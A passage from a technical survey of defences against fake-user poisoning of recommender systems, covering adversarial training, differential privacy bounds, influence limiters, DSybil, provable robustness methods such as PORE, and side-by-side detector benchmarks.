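An attacker who knows that an operator uses adversarial training can include it in the surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues tried this against VAT by recomputing the DP attack for the defended recommender. The hit ratio was 0.033%, compared with 0.028% for the ordinary DP attack, 0.049% for the best other defence and 0.201% for no defence. The result is encouraging, but the test was not severe, because DP optimises only the choice of filler items and was already the attack that VAT handled best on matrix factorisation. The team could not adapt Rev, a stronger attack that depends closely on the recommender's loss function, so these experiments do not show what a fully adapted version of it would achieve.

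VAT and PamaCF also create a new weakness in principle, because they protect users unevenly. An attacker who can estimate which users get the smallest perturbations could target them. If low-loss users are the easiest to reach, VAT's intended allocation leaves only users who are harder to reach exposed. PamaCF's allocation depends instead on the length of a user's vector, which need not match how attractive that user is to an attacker.

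One response has been to combine adversarial training with other defences. In *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, Long, Chen and Chen build on methods such as VAT by also cleaning the training data. This could remove the fake triples that adversarial training otherwise reinforces, but it brings back the risk of removing genuine ones.

*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) protects each user's recommendations as they are made, instead of trying to make the whole model robust. Before making predictions for a user, the system trains the model a little more on data from that user's neighbourhood, so that it partly forgets what it learned from fake users elsewhere. In tests on four datasets, this greatly reduced the effect of targeted attacks. The method works with many kinds of recommender and leaves their ordinary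 training unchanged, but users have to wait while the additional training runs. It also relies on the neighbourhood being mostly genuine, and attackers design fake users, such as the three that resembled Alice, to be neighbours of the people they are targeting.

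## Does differential privacy limit what fake users can achieve?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a calculation. Researchers developed it to keep that data secret, and recommendations can reveal private data. *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (Liu, Wang and Smola, 2015) gives the example of a couple who both use a service that suggests places to visit. Their location histories are so alike that each may receive recommendations for places the other has been, including some the other wants to keep private.

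If the recommendations would be almost the same without a person's data, they can reveal very little about that person. By the same reasoning, if they would be almost the same without a particular fake user, that fake user has achieved very little.

### From one fake user to many

A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one user's data, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

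$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from random noise that the algorithm adds, so two training runs on the same data give different models. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stricter guarantee. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, one user can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105, and at $\epsilon = 1$ by at most 2.72. The second parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions, and the strictest version sets it to 0.

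An attacker controls several users, so we need a limit for groups. Start with the genuine data $D_0$ and add fake users one at a time to get $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k$. Let $S$ contain every model that would put the target in Alice's top ten, and let $p_j$ be the probability that training on $D_j$ produces such a model. With $\delta = 0$, each fake user multiplies this probability by at most $e^\epsilon$, so

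$$p_k \le e^{\epsilon} p_{k-1} \le e^{2\epsilon} p_{k-2} \le \dots \le e^{k\epsilon} p_0$$

This derivation does not depend on how the attacker chose the profiles, so the limit covers both optimised and random attacks. Averaging over all users gives the same limit for the expected hit ratio.

Suppose the target has a 0.1% chance of reaching Alice's list without an attack, and the attacker adds ten fake users. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack can raise that chance to at most $0.1\% \times e^{1}$, or about 0.27%. At $\epsilon = 1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the bound is over 2,000%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%.

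Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proposed differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning. They also turned the result round to give the smallest number of changes an attacker needs. To multiply the probability of an outcome by $\tau$, the attacker needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\epsilon}$$

Raising the target's chance from 0.1% to 10% therefore takes at least 47 fake users at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but possibly only five at $\epsilon = 1$. Mao and colleagues' IndirectAD attack reached 1.14% of its intended audience on Amazon Books with ten fake users. If the target had started at 0.1%, a guarantee with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would have ruled out this result, because it would take at least 25 fake users. At $\epsilon = 1$, three might be enough, so the guarantee would not have ruled it out.

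The limit depends on the number of fake users, not on their share of all users. Keeping the factor down to $e$ against 5,000 fake accounts, a small share of the users on a very large site, would require $\epsilon = 0.0002$. An $\epsilon$ around 1 can be reasonable for privacy, where the aim is to protect one person at a time, but it gives little protection against a group of fake users.

Honest users face the same limit. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, ten real fans of a new film can't raise its chance of being recommended from 0.1% to more than 0.27%.

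When $\delta$ is above 0, the allowance also grows with each fake user:

$$p_k \le e^{k\epsilon} p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the extra term is only 0.016 percentage points for ten fake users but 1.4 points for 50. Ma and colleagues also noted that when $\delta = 0$, no attack can reduce the attacker's expected distance from their goal to zero, unless it was zero already. With a positive $\delta$, a finite number of changes might do so.

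### Whole users or single ratings

These calculations assume user-level privacy, where the guarantee covers everything a user does. Rating-level privacy is weaker because it considers datasets that differ in only one rating. A fake user who submits 50 ratings then counts as 50 changes, and the factor for $k$ such users is $e^{50k\epsilon}$. The table gives the highest chance the target could reach, starting from 0.1%, if each fake user submits 50 ratings.

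| What the guarantee covers | $\epsilon$ | 1 fake user | 10 fake users | 50 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole users | 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 14.8% |
| Whole users | 1 | 0.27% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Single ratings | 0.1 | 14.8% | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Single ratings | 1 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

A rating-level guarantee would need $\epsilon = 0.002$ to match the first row, and the operator would have to limit each user to 50 ratings. *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* (2020) describes several factorisation methods that protect a single rating or item instead of a user's whole record. If a method hides only how many stars a user gave, and not which items they rated, its guarantee doesn't cover the addition of new ratings. Many optimised attacks improve the choice of items that fake users rate.

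User-level privacy is harder to achieve. *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (Jain, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2017) presented the first collaborative filtering algorithm with both a user-level guarantee and a proof that its predictions become accurate with enough data. The guarantee is joint differential privacy, which allows a user's ratings to affect their own recommendations but requires that they have little effect on anyone else's. This is enough for a defender, because an attacker gains nothing from the recommendations that fake users receive.

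The proof of accuracy requires the number of users to grow faster than $n^{5/4}$, where $n$ is the number of items. For the 1,682 films in MovieLens 100K, $n^{5/4}$ is about 10,800, while the dataset has 943 users. The condition describes growth, so 10,800 is not an exact minimum, but the comparison suggests that user-level privacy suits sites with many users and relatively few items. The proof also requires each user to rate at least $\sqrt{n}$ items chosen at random, but real people don't choose films at random.

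### How noise enters a recommender

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one user's contribution. If the operator publishes the average of a film's $n$ ratings, changing one rating from 1 to 5 moves that average by $4/n$. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of $4/(n\epsilon)$, makes the result $\epsilon$-differentially private. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the typical noise is 0.1 stars for a film with 400 ratings. For a film with five ratings it is 8 stars, which makes the average useless.

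In 2009, Mironov and McSherry, in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, applied this idea to the leading algorithms from the Netflix Prize. Their method has a private learning stage and a personal recommendation stage:

1. Calculate each film's average with noise, and pull the averages of rarely rated films towards the overall average.
2. Subtract these averages and each user's own average from the ratings, and cut off extreme values.
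3. Build a table of how the ratings of each pair of films vary together, giving less weight to each rating from people who rate many films, and add noise to the table.
4. Use a nearest-neighbour or factorisation method on this table, together with Alice's own ratings, to make her recommendations.

Only the first three steps need to protect other people's data, because later calculations on a private result cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. The private recommenders were still more accurate than Cinematch, Netflix's own system at the time.

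A second approach adds the noise to the training objective. Hua, Xia and Zhong, in *Differentially Private Matrix Factorization*, used it in 2015 to hide ratings from a recommender that users don't trust. In its simplest form, this approach adds a term $b_i^\top q_i$ for each item, where $b_i$ is a random vector. If we hold the user vectors fixed, the best item vector becomes

$$q_i = \Big(\sum_u p_u p_u^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_u r_{u,i}\,p_u - \tfrac{1}{2} b_i\Big)$$

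The noise enters the second sum much as a fake rating would. Suppose again that there is one factor, every user's value for it is 1, and $\lambda = 1$. A random $b_i$ of −12 raises the predicted rating by 1 star if the film has five ratings, but by only 0.012 if it has 500. The noise therefore most disturbs the predictions for films with few ratings, which are also the ones that fake users can change most easily.

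The algorithm can also add noise to the gradients, the small changes that training makes to the vectors. For user-level privacy, it gathers all the changes that one user's ratings would make to the item vectors, shrinks them if their combined length exceeds a fixed limit, and adds noise in proportion to that limit.

This kind of privacy weakens an attack less when the attacker chooses fillers that the model already predicts well, because each rating's pull is proportional to its prediction error. If the target's error is 3 stars and each of 50 fillers has an error of 1 star, the pull on the target is 39% of the permitted length. If the fillers' errors are only 0.3 stars, it is 82%.

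Liu and colleagues instead chose the whole model at random, with better models more likely. If $F$ is a model's total squared error plus the usual penalty, its probability is proportional to

$$e^{-\epsilon F / 4B}$$

where $B$ is the most that one user can add to the error. They kept $B$ small by deleting some ratings from the most active users, or by giving each of their ratings less weight. If users keep at most 100 ratings and no squared error exceeds 25, then $B = 2{,}500$. At $\epsilon = 1$, a model with a total error 10,000 higher than another's is only 2.7 times less likely.

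A difference of 10,000 is 0.1 per rating on MovieLens 100K, which is enough to matter, but only 0.0001 per rating on the Netflix Prize's 100 million ratings. Privacy therefore reduces accuracy much less on large datasets, and Liu and colleagues reported accuracy close to ordinary factorisation at a meaningful level of privacy. But a site with more users may also face more fake ones.

### What happened when attackers faced private models

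Ma and colleagues tested how effectively an attacker could poison models that classify data or predict a number. The attacker knew all the training data and the algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm would draw, and could alter up to $k$ training examples. In the most effective method, the attacker first solved an easier problem in which every example could change, with a penalty for large changes. The attacker then selected the $k$ examples that had changed most and adjusted those step by step to do as much damage as possible.

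In a test with 317 artificial examples and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker tried to move the model towards a chosen set of parameters. The measure of failure was half the average squared distance from those parameters. Altering ten examples didn't reduce it much, leaving it at 3.43, while altering all 317 reduced it to 1.20.

Larger attacks succeeded on real data. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, also with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacks pushed the model towards classifying a small cluster of patients with abnormal spines as normal. On data about 1,598 red wines, with $\epsilon = 1$, altering 100 examples (6.3%) substantially raised the predicted score of one of the worst wines.

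The attacks still did much less damage than the theory allows. With 100 changes and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cost could fall by a factor of about 22,000. Ma and colleagues suggested that the proof may be too pessimistic because it ignores how a particular model learns, or that stronger attacks may exist. The noise probably explains part of the gap, since it scatters the model around the point the attacker has moved it to, which keeps the average distance from the goal above zero. When $\epsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, reducing the noise, the attacks came closer to the theoretical limit.

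Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used the same connection in reverse, to measure how private an algorithm is in practice. If five poisoned examples raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 20%, the algorithm can't be differentially private with $\delta = 0$ and $\epsilon$ below $\ln(20)/5$, or about 0.6. A strong poisoning attack can therefore show that an algorithm's privacy guarantee is weak, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the algorithm is private.

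The most direct experiment on recommenders is by Wadhwa, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Differentially Private Recommender Systems*. They used common types of shilling attack to add fake users to real data, then compared the predictions of ordinary matrix factorisation and a differentially private version. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the private version was more robust and reduced the benefit to the attacker in most cases.

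Four of the researchers are also named as inventors on a patent document, *Methods and Apparatuses for Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Recommender Systems* (Korpeoglu, Shahrasbi and colleagues), which describes the same kind of defence for an online marketplace. The document shows commercial interest in the idea, but not how well the defence works.

The evidence supports differential privacy as a partial defence against poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues go further, writing that it is widely accepted as an excellent one. Factorisation already resists common shilling attacks better than other kinds, and an attacker who optimised profiles against the private model could be more effective. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, protection weakened as the number of altered examples grew.

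### Is the guarantee responsible?

If a private recommender gives useful recommendations and also withstands a 5% attack on MovieLens 100K, which means 47 fake users, the privacy guarantee probably isn't the reason. At $\epsilon = 1$, the guarantee is useless against so many. To ensure that they could no more than double the target's chance, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.015. An average film in this dataset has 59 ratings, and the noise needed to publish its average rating at that level would typically be 4.6 stars. The recommender would have to ignore almost everything users thought of the film.

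Noise added to the finished predictions can't reduce the expected prediction shift, so it isn't a complete explanation either. In the earlier example of a film with 30 genuine 2s and five fake 5s, the fake users raised the mean from 2 to 2.43. Noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative makes any single result less predictable, but the average over many training runs is still 2.43.

Noise can lower an attack's hit ratio because it reorders the items near the top of people's lists and will sometimes push a promoted target out. It also pushes out good recommendations.

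The other parts of a private recommender do limit an attacker directly. Every method described above restricts how much one user can contribute, because otherwise no finite amount of noise would hide that user. Liu and colleagues pointed out that deleting or down-weighting the ratings of very active users also limits a malicious user's impact. These steps and a stronger penalty on the size of the vectors all work without any noise.

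Comparing ordinary factorisation with private factorisation can't separate these effects, because the two models differ in several ways. A better test would include a third model with the same limits on each user but no noise. If it resisted attacks as well as the private one, an operator who cared only about poisoning could use it and keep the accuracy that noise takes away. The calculations above suggest that it often would when there are dozens of fake users. When there are only two or three, a strict privacy guarantee limits the damage, whatever else the recommender does.

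### When users add the noise themselves

Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the operator, because each user's device adds noise before sending anything. In the factorisation methods that *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications* describes, the device calculates the user's gradient and randomly alters it. The guarantee assumes that every device follows these instructions, but an attacker can skip the noise and send whatever best serves the attack. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) studies such attacks on systems that estimate how a population ranks a set of items.

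Local privacy can make poisoning easier, as a simple survey shows. Each device reports whether its user likes a film, giving the true answer with probability $e^\epsilon/(1 + e^\epsilon)$ and the opposite answer otherwise. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, only 52.5% of the answers are true. The operator corrects for this by scaling up the small difference between the answers from fans and non-fans, so that each genuine fan counts as one person on average.

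A fake user who skips the random step and always answers yes counts as 10.5 people. At $\epsilon = 1$ the same fake user would count as 1.6, so here stricter privacy gives the attacker more influence.

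## What resistance to fake users can be proved?

Many of the defences described so far, including PCA detection and GraphRfi, worked until somebody designed an attack against them. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, called this a "cat-and-mouse game" and tried to end it with a proof. Differential privacy also provides a provable guarantee, but a weak one against dozens of fake users. Other researchers have proved limits on how much an attack can harm one person's predictions in total, how much it can distort them on average, and how many recommended items it can replace.

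### Making raters earn their influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the influence limiter, an algorithm they introduced a year earlier. It borrows an idea from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose money according to how much they improve or worsen the market's forecast. When someone rates a film, the limiter records how far the rating moves the prediction for another user, Alice. If Alice later rates the film herself, the limiter calculates whether the change helped or harmed her. A rater's next rating can do no more harm to Alice than the net help they have given her so far, plus a small starting allowance of $c/n$.

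A recommender is $(n, c)$-robust if an attacker with at most $n$ fake identities can't do more than $c$ of immediate damage in total across all items. Damage is the increase in the recommender's prediction error. Since the limiter never lets one identity do more than $c/n$ of net damage, $n$ identities together can't do more than $c$. The proof requires some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

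Suppose the operator wants to limit the total damage from ten fake users to 1, so each starts with an allowance of 0.1. The recommender predicts the probability that Alice will like a film, and the damage is the increase in squared error. Before the fake user rates a film, the prediction is always 0.5. The fake user praises every film, which would raise the prediction to 1 if the rating counted in full. The limiter uses the allowance to set how far the prediction moves. An allowance of 0.1 moves it 10% of the way, to 0.55. This keeps the damage within the allowance because the squared error cannot exceed 1.

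| Film | Alice's opinion | Allowance before | Prediction after the rating | Change in squared error | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes it | 0.100 | 0.550 | −0.048 | 0.148 |
| 2 | Likes it | 0.148 | 0.574 | −0.068 | 0.216 |
| 3 | Likes it | 0.216 | 0.608 | −0.096 | 0.312 |
| 4 | Dislikes it | 0.312 | 0.656 | +0.180 | 0.132 |
| 5 | Dislikes it | 0.132 | 0.566 | +0.070 | 0.062 |
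| 6 | Dislikes it | 0.062 | 0.531 | +0.032 | 0.030 |

The fake user gains influence by rating three films honestly, then uses it to promote three bad films. Over all six films, Alice's total error rises by only 0.07. However long the fake user continues, the total cannot exceed 0.1.

A genuine rater starts with the same small allowance, so the recommender wastes much of what they contribute at first. If Bob's ratings always match Alice's opinion, his allowance grows by up to half with each film. He needs seven films to reach full influence when the operator is guarding against ten fake users, 13 when there may be 100, and 19 when there may be 1,000, or about six more films for each tenfold increase in $n$. Resnick and Sami proved that, in general, the information lost from each genuine rater is at most $O(\log(n/c))$.

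They also proved that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. Any $(n, c)$-robust recommender must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine rater in proportion to $\log(n/c)$. The proof uses fake users who rate at random. If 1,000 of them toss a coin for each film, about one will agree with Alice on all of the first ten films. A recommender that fully trusts anyone who has agreed with Alice ten times out of ten will trust that fake user too. With a million fake users, the same thing happens after 20 films.

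No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake identities. As $n$ grows, the recommender has to ignore genuine raters for longer, and if $n$ has no limit, it has to ignore them altogether. An operator who wants this kind of guarantee must also make accounts hard to create.

The guarantee counts only the immediate change in a prediction. A fake rating might leave today's prediction alone but alter which users the recommender treats as similar to Alice. If an honest user's next rating then makes the prediction worse, the limiter attributes the harm to the honest user. Resnick and Sami acknowledged that this threat is more serious for recommenders than for markets, because attackers can easily predict how a well-known algorithm will respond to their ratings.

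Limiting the net error also doesn't stop someone from promoting an item. The fake user in the table raised the prediction for film 4 from 0.5 to 0.656 and offset this with good advice about other films. The limiter learns only from films that Alice rates after the other person has, and in a large catalogue many pairs of users will never have 19 such films. Giving a group of people the same recommendations would let the limiter treat them as one user and learn from more ratings, but the recommendations would be less personal.

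### Surviving billions of fake votes

In 2009, Yu, Shi and colleagues objected in *DSybil* that some earlier proofs assumed that all users vote in every round, in a fixed order. Their system, also called DSybil, does not need this assumption. It is designed for items that are either good or bad, such as stories on the news site Digg, where a market in paid votes had already developed.

DSybil also learns from Alice's feedback whom she should trust, but users gain no trust by voting for an item that already has enough support from users she trusts. This makes it harder for fake users to build trust by copying popular opinion. Alice consumes at most $O(D \log M)$ bad items, which Yu and colleagues proved is the best possible bound. $M$ is the largest number of fake users who vote on any one item. $D$ is the smallest number of honest users whose votes together cover a large share of the good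 items, such as 60%. On real sites $D$ tends to be small, because a few very active people cast a large share of the votes.

In experiments on a year of Digg data, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each story had an average of 1,239 honest voters and could have up to 10 billion fake ones. If Alice had been using the system for a day before the attack began, about 6% were bad. This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because DSybil still needs some limit on $M$, but a loose limit is enough because the damage grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Yu and colleagues suggest that once an item has attracted a suspicious number of votes, every voting account should have to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so an attacker would need about a million computers to keep 10 billion accounts voting.

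One drawback is that Alice has to consume some bad items, and report what she thought of them, before DSybil can identify which users to distrust. The system doesn't handle star ratings. Its guarantee also depends on honest people with tastes like hers voting often enough to keep $D$ small, which may not happen if her interests are unusual.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) addresses that last concern in a related setting, where members of a community decide whether to deal with one another. Its worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist.

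### Distortion that fades as a user rates more

These systems keep a record of each rater's past influence. Some prediction methods, such as the linear models in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* (2010), achieve a similar effect without one. Yan and Van Roy's *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) gives the full proof.

They studied recommenders that learn a probability for every possible set of tastes, and then predict Alice's next rating from those she has already given. Such a recommender is linear if combining two sets of users simply averages what it would have learned from each, in proportion to their size. If a fraction $r$ of the users are fake, the recommender learns

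$$P = (1-r)\,P_{\text{honest}} + r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

As Alice rates more films, it becomes clearer that her ratings come from $P_{\text{honest}}$, so the fake part has less effect on later predictions. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $x$ be the first $m$ ratings Alice gives. Since $P(x)$ is at least $(1-r)P_{\text{honest}}(x)$,

$$\ln \frac{P_{\text{honest}}(x)}{P(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

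Averaged over honest users, the left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is also the sum of the divergences for the $m$ separate predictions. The total distortion therefore has a fixed limit however many films Alice rates, and

$$\text{average distortion per prediction} \le \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

This guarantee covers every attack strategy, even if the attackers cooperate and have seen all the honest data. For example, suppose a recommender correctly predicts whether people will like a film 80% of the time, and 10% of its data is fake. It can keep its accuracy at 75% or better by asking each new user to rate 21 films before it recommends anything. By the same formula, about two films are enough if 1% of the data is fake, but it takes 139 if half of it is.

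Nearest-neighbour methods have no such property, as Yan and Van Roy showed with an invented dataset in which all honest users agree about every film but each has rated only some of them. For every honest user, the attacker creates a fake one who copies all their ratings and fills the gaps with wrong ones. However many films Alice has rated, the neighbours who match her best on those films include three equally large groups:

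- honest users who rated the next film correctly
- fake users who copied that correct rating
- fake users who invented a wrong rating because the person they copied had not rated the film

A third of the neighbours are therefore always wrong about all the other films, so the prediction for each of those films is 2/3 instead of 1. Making these mistakes does not improve the recommender's choice of neighbours.

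Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix ratings of 500 films by 4,000 users. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake users who promoted half of the films. One of the algorithms, kernel density estimation, is linear. It gives each user in the data a weight that shrinks whenever their rating differs from Alice's. A one-star difference cuts the weight to roughly a fifth, so a fake user who repeatedly disagrees with her soon has almost no weight.

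Kernel density estimation and a naive Bayes method, which behaves like a linear one when there is enough data, always stayed within the proved limit. The nearest-neighbour method exceeded the limit by a wide margin and made the least accurate predictions for people who had rated many films. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system, but the two robust methods did not sacrifice accuracy relative to the nearest-neighbour method.

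The theory also helps to explain the earlier finding that recommenders based on PLSA resisted average attacks much better than nearest neighbours. Under certain assumptions, PLSA recommenders also become linear as the data grows. But the proof for such methods is weaker. It assumes that honest and fake users each draw their ratings independently from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs profiles in response to the honest data.

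Yan and Van Roy warn that their guarantee covers overall distortion, and that an attack may still significantly affect an individual product. For a linear method, the formula implies a weak limit for a single film, because the distortion in one prediction can't exceed the total. With as many fake users as in the attack that raised Lam and Riedl's user-based predictions by 1.30 stars, a linear method's prediction for one film could shift by at most about 0.33 stars, averaged over honest users who behave as the model expects. This limit doesn't shrink as Alice rates more films. It may also be too loose to keep a target film off her list, since many films have nearly the same predicted rating.

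### Voting among recommenders trained on samples

PORE limits how much fake users can change the recommendation list itself, and it works with any recommendation algorithm. The operator draws many random samples of users, trains a separate recommender on each, and combines their votes to choose what to show each user. A few fake users can't be in every sample, and a recommender trained on a sample without them is exactly what it would have been without the attack.

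If an attacker adds ten fake users to the 943 genuine ones in MovieLens 100K, the probability that a sample of $s$ users contains no fake ones is

$$\frac{\binom{943}{s}}{\binom{953}{s}}$$

The probability that a sample contains no fake users is about 0.58 for samples of 50 users and 0.09 for samples of 200. However, smaller samples give each recommender less data to learn from.

We can turn this into a guarantee by counting votes. PORE recommends items only to users in the sample, so consider 1,000 recommenders trained on samples of 50 that include Alice. About 588 of them have no fake users. Suppose that each recommender votes for one film, that the clean ones split their votes equally among six films, and that the ten films with the most votes go on Alice's list. Each of the six then has 98 votes. To push one of them off the list, the attacker must get five other films to at least 98 votes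 each, which takes 490 votes. Even if the attacker completely controls every recommender with a fake user in its sample, that gives only 412 votes, so all six films stay on the list.

If the clean votes were split among seven films, each would have 84 votes, and the attacker would need to lift only four other films above that number. That would take about 340 votes, so the guarantee would fail.

The theorem generalises this count. A recommender is $(e, r)$-provably robust for Alice if at least $r$ of the $N$ items it would have shown her remain on her list when there are up to $e$ fake users, whatever ratings they submit. Let $p_i$ be the share of all the recommenders trained on clean data that recommend item $i$ to her. When each recommender votes for one item, and leaving out a small rounding correction, PORE guarantees the largest $r$ for which

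$$\underline{p}_{r} > \min\left(\min_{1 \le k \le N-r+1} \frac{\overline{P}_{k} + \sigma}{k},\;\; \overline{P}_1 + \sigma\right)$$

The left side is a lower bound on the share for the $r$-th strongest item on her original list. The right side concerns its rivals, which are the $N-r+1$ strongest items outside that list. $\overline{P}_{k}$ is an upper bound on the combined share of the $k$ weakest rivals, and $\sigma$ stands for the extra votes that the attacker can supply:

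$$\sigma = \frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}} - \frac{s}{n}$$

where $n$ is now the number of genuine users. Dividing by $k$ reflects the fact that the attacker has to share these votes among several rivals. Earlier guarantees for classifiers considered one label at a time, and when Jia and colleagues adapted such a method to recommenders, PORE did substantially better. On MovieLens 10M, the adapted method could guarantee nothing against even one fake user.

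The theorem also limits what PORE can guarantee. With one vote per recommender and a list of ten, PORE can protect $r$ films only if more than $r/11$ of the recommenders that include Alice are free of fake users. This gives the following maximums for MovieLens 100K.

| Fake users | Most films protected, samples of 50 | Most films protected, samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
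| 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 |

Actual guarantees are usually lower, because the clean recommenders also spread votes over other films. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, larger samples protected more of the films that people really wanted when there were few fake users, but protection fell faster as fake users were added. This is probably because recommenders trained on more people agree with one another more often. Their main tests on this dataset used samples of 200, which can't protect any film against more than ten fake users, or an attack size of about 1%.

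PORE costs little accuracy. The table gives the share of top-ten recommendations that were among each user's held-out films, with no attack.

| Data and algorithm | One recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens 100K, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens 1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens 1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These figures come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the 200 and 500 in the main robustness tests. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack was similar for different sample sizes, so the difference in size probably matters little.

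The defence takes much more computation than training a single recommender. Training one on every possible sample would be impossible, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 and used the vote counts to estimate the bounds on each $p_i$. They set the confidence level so that the chance of a wrong guarantee for even one user was at most 0.1%. With 200 users per sample, the 100,000 recommenders together process about 21,000 times as many user records as one recommender trained on all of MovieLens 100K. They can run in parallel, and far fewer are needed for good recommendations, but fewer votes give looser bounds and weaker guarantees. For MovieLens 10M, the team trained only 1,000 because each recommender took longer to train.

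Calculating the guarantee also requires data that contains no fake users. If the data may already be poisoned, the operator can still train on samples and hold the vote, but can't directly calculate how many films are safe.

PORE's guarantee is designed for attacks that spoil recommendations in general. If it protects six of Alice's ten films, a push attack can still put its target in one of the other four places. Only a guarantee for all ten would keep the target out, and in the table above that is possible only with one fake user and samples of 50. Jia and colleagues left to future work a limit on how many people see a target item, but the differential privacy bound does cover that case.

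### Limiting how much each fake user can rate

PORE's guarantee allows for fake users who rate every film, although these are easy to spot. Jia and colleagues suggested that assuming a limit on the number of ratings from each fake user would allow stronger guarantees. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this for graph models. It assumes that the attacker can add a fixed number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges. The method makes many copies of the graph, randomly deletes some nodes and edges from each, and takes a vote among the resulting predictions.

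Deleting nodes as well as edges makes a copy much more likely to be free of fake ratings. Suppose ten fake users give five ratings each, and we delete each edge with probability 0.9. All 50 fake ratings disappear from a copy with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If we also delete each node with probability 0.9, a fake user has no effect if either its node or all five of its edges disappear. The probability of this is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.959, for each fake user, and about 66% for all ten. These deletion rates would also remove at least 99% of the genuine ratings from each copy, so the operator again has to choose between accuracy and a stronger guarantee.

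In node classification tests, two versions of the method guaranteed correct answers for 35% and 55% of nodes against ten added nodes with up to five edges each. Two existing methods that Lai and colleagues adapted for comparison guaranteed none. The team also applied the method to recommendation by treating the items to recommend as a user's labels, and it guaranteed more correct recommendations than a method designed for recommenders.

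However, five ratings per fake user is a tight limit, since the average MovieLens 100K user has 106. If fake users also rate 106 films each, deleting edges almost never removes a whole profile, so nearly all the protection comes from deleting users, as PORE's sampling also does.

More recent recommenders come with a different kind of proof, which shows that the amount of unwanted content in people's feeds stays below a limit. They calculate this limit from clicks on buttons such as "Not interested". Fake users can click these buttons too, so a guarantee that relies on the clicks being genuine doesn't by itself protect against poisoning.

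## How well do the defences hold up when tested side by side?

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the datasets, attacks and rival defences for its tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Some experiments have run multiple defences against the same attacks, and several looked weaker than they had in their inventors' own tests.

### Six detectors in one library

RecAD (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is a software library designed to make side-by-side comparisons routine. It keeps datasets, attacks, detectors and recommenders in separate modules, so a researcher can replace one without changing the others. It also controls how much of the data each attacker can see. The team used it to run eight attacks on three datasets, then tested six detectors against five of those attacks.

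Several attacks failed even with no defence in place. On MovieLens 1M, the target items' top-ten hit ratio was 0.50% without an attack, 0.94% under Leg-UP (the strongest attack by this measure) and 0.16% under an average attack. A defence tested only against the average attack on MovieLens could therefore look successful without having any effect. Leg-UP had a much larger effect on Amazon games data with 3,179 users, where it raised the hit ratio from zero to 18.5%.

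The next table gives each detector's precision and recall for fake users created by Leg-UP, which learns to imitate real profiles, and by the older segment attack.

| Detector | Labelled examples | Leg-UP precision | Leg-UP recall | Segment precision | Segment recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDetector | Many | 91% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CoDetector | Many | 84% | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| DegreeSAD | Many | 72% | 63% | 72% | 63% |
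| SemiSAD | A few | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAP | None | 100% | 33% | 97% | 97% |
| PCA | None | 17% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

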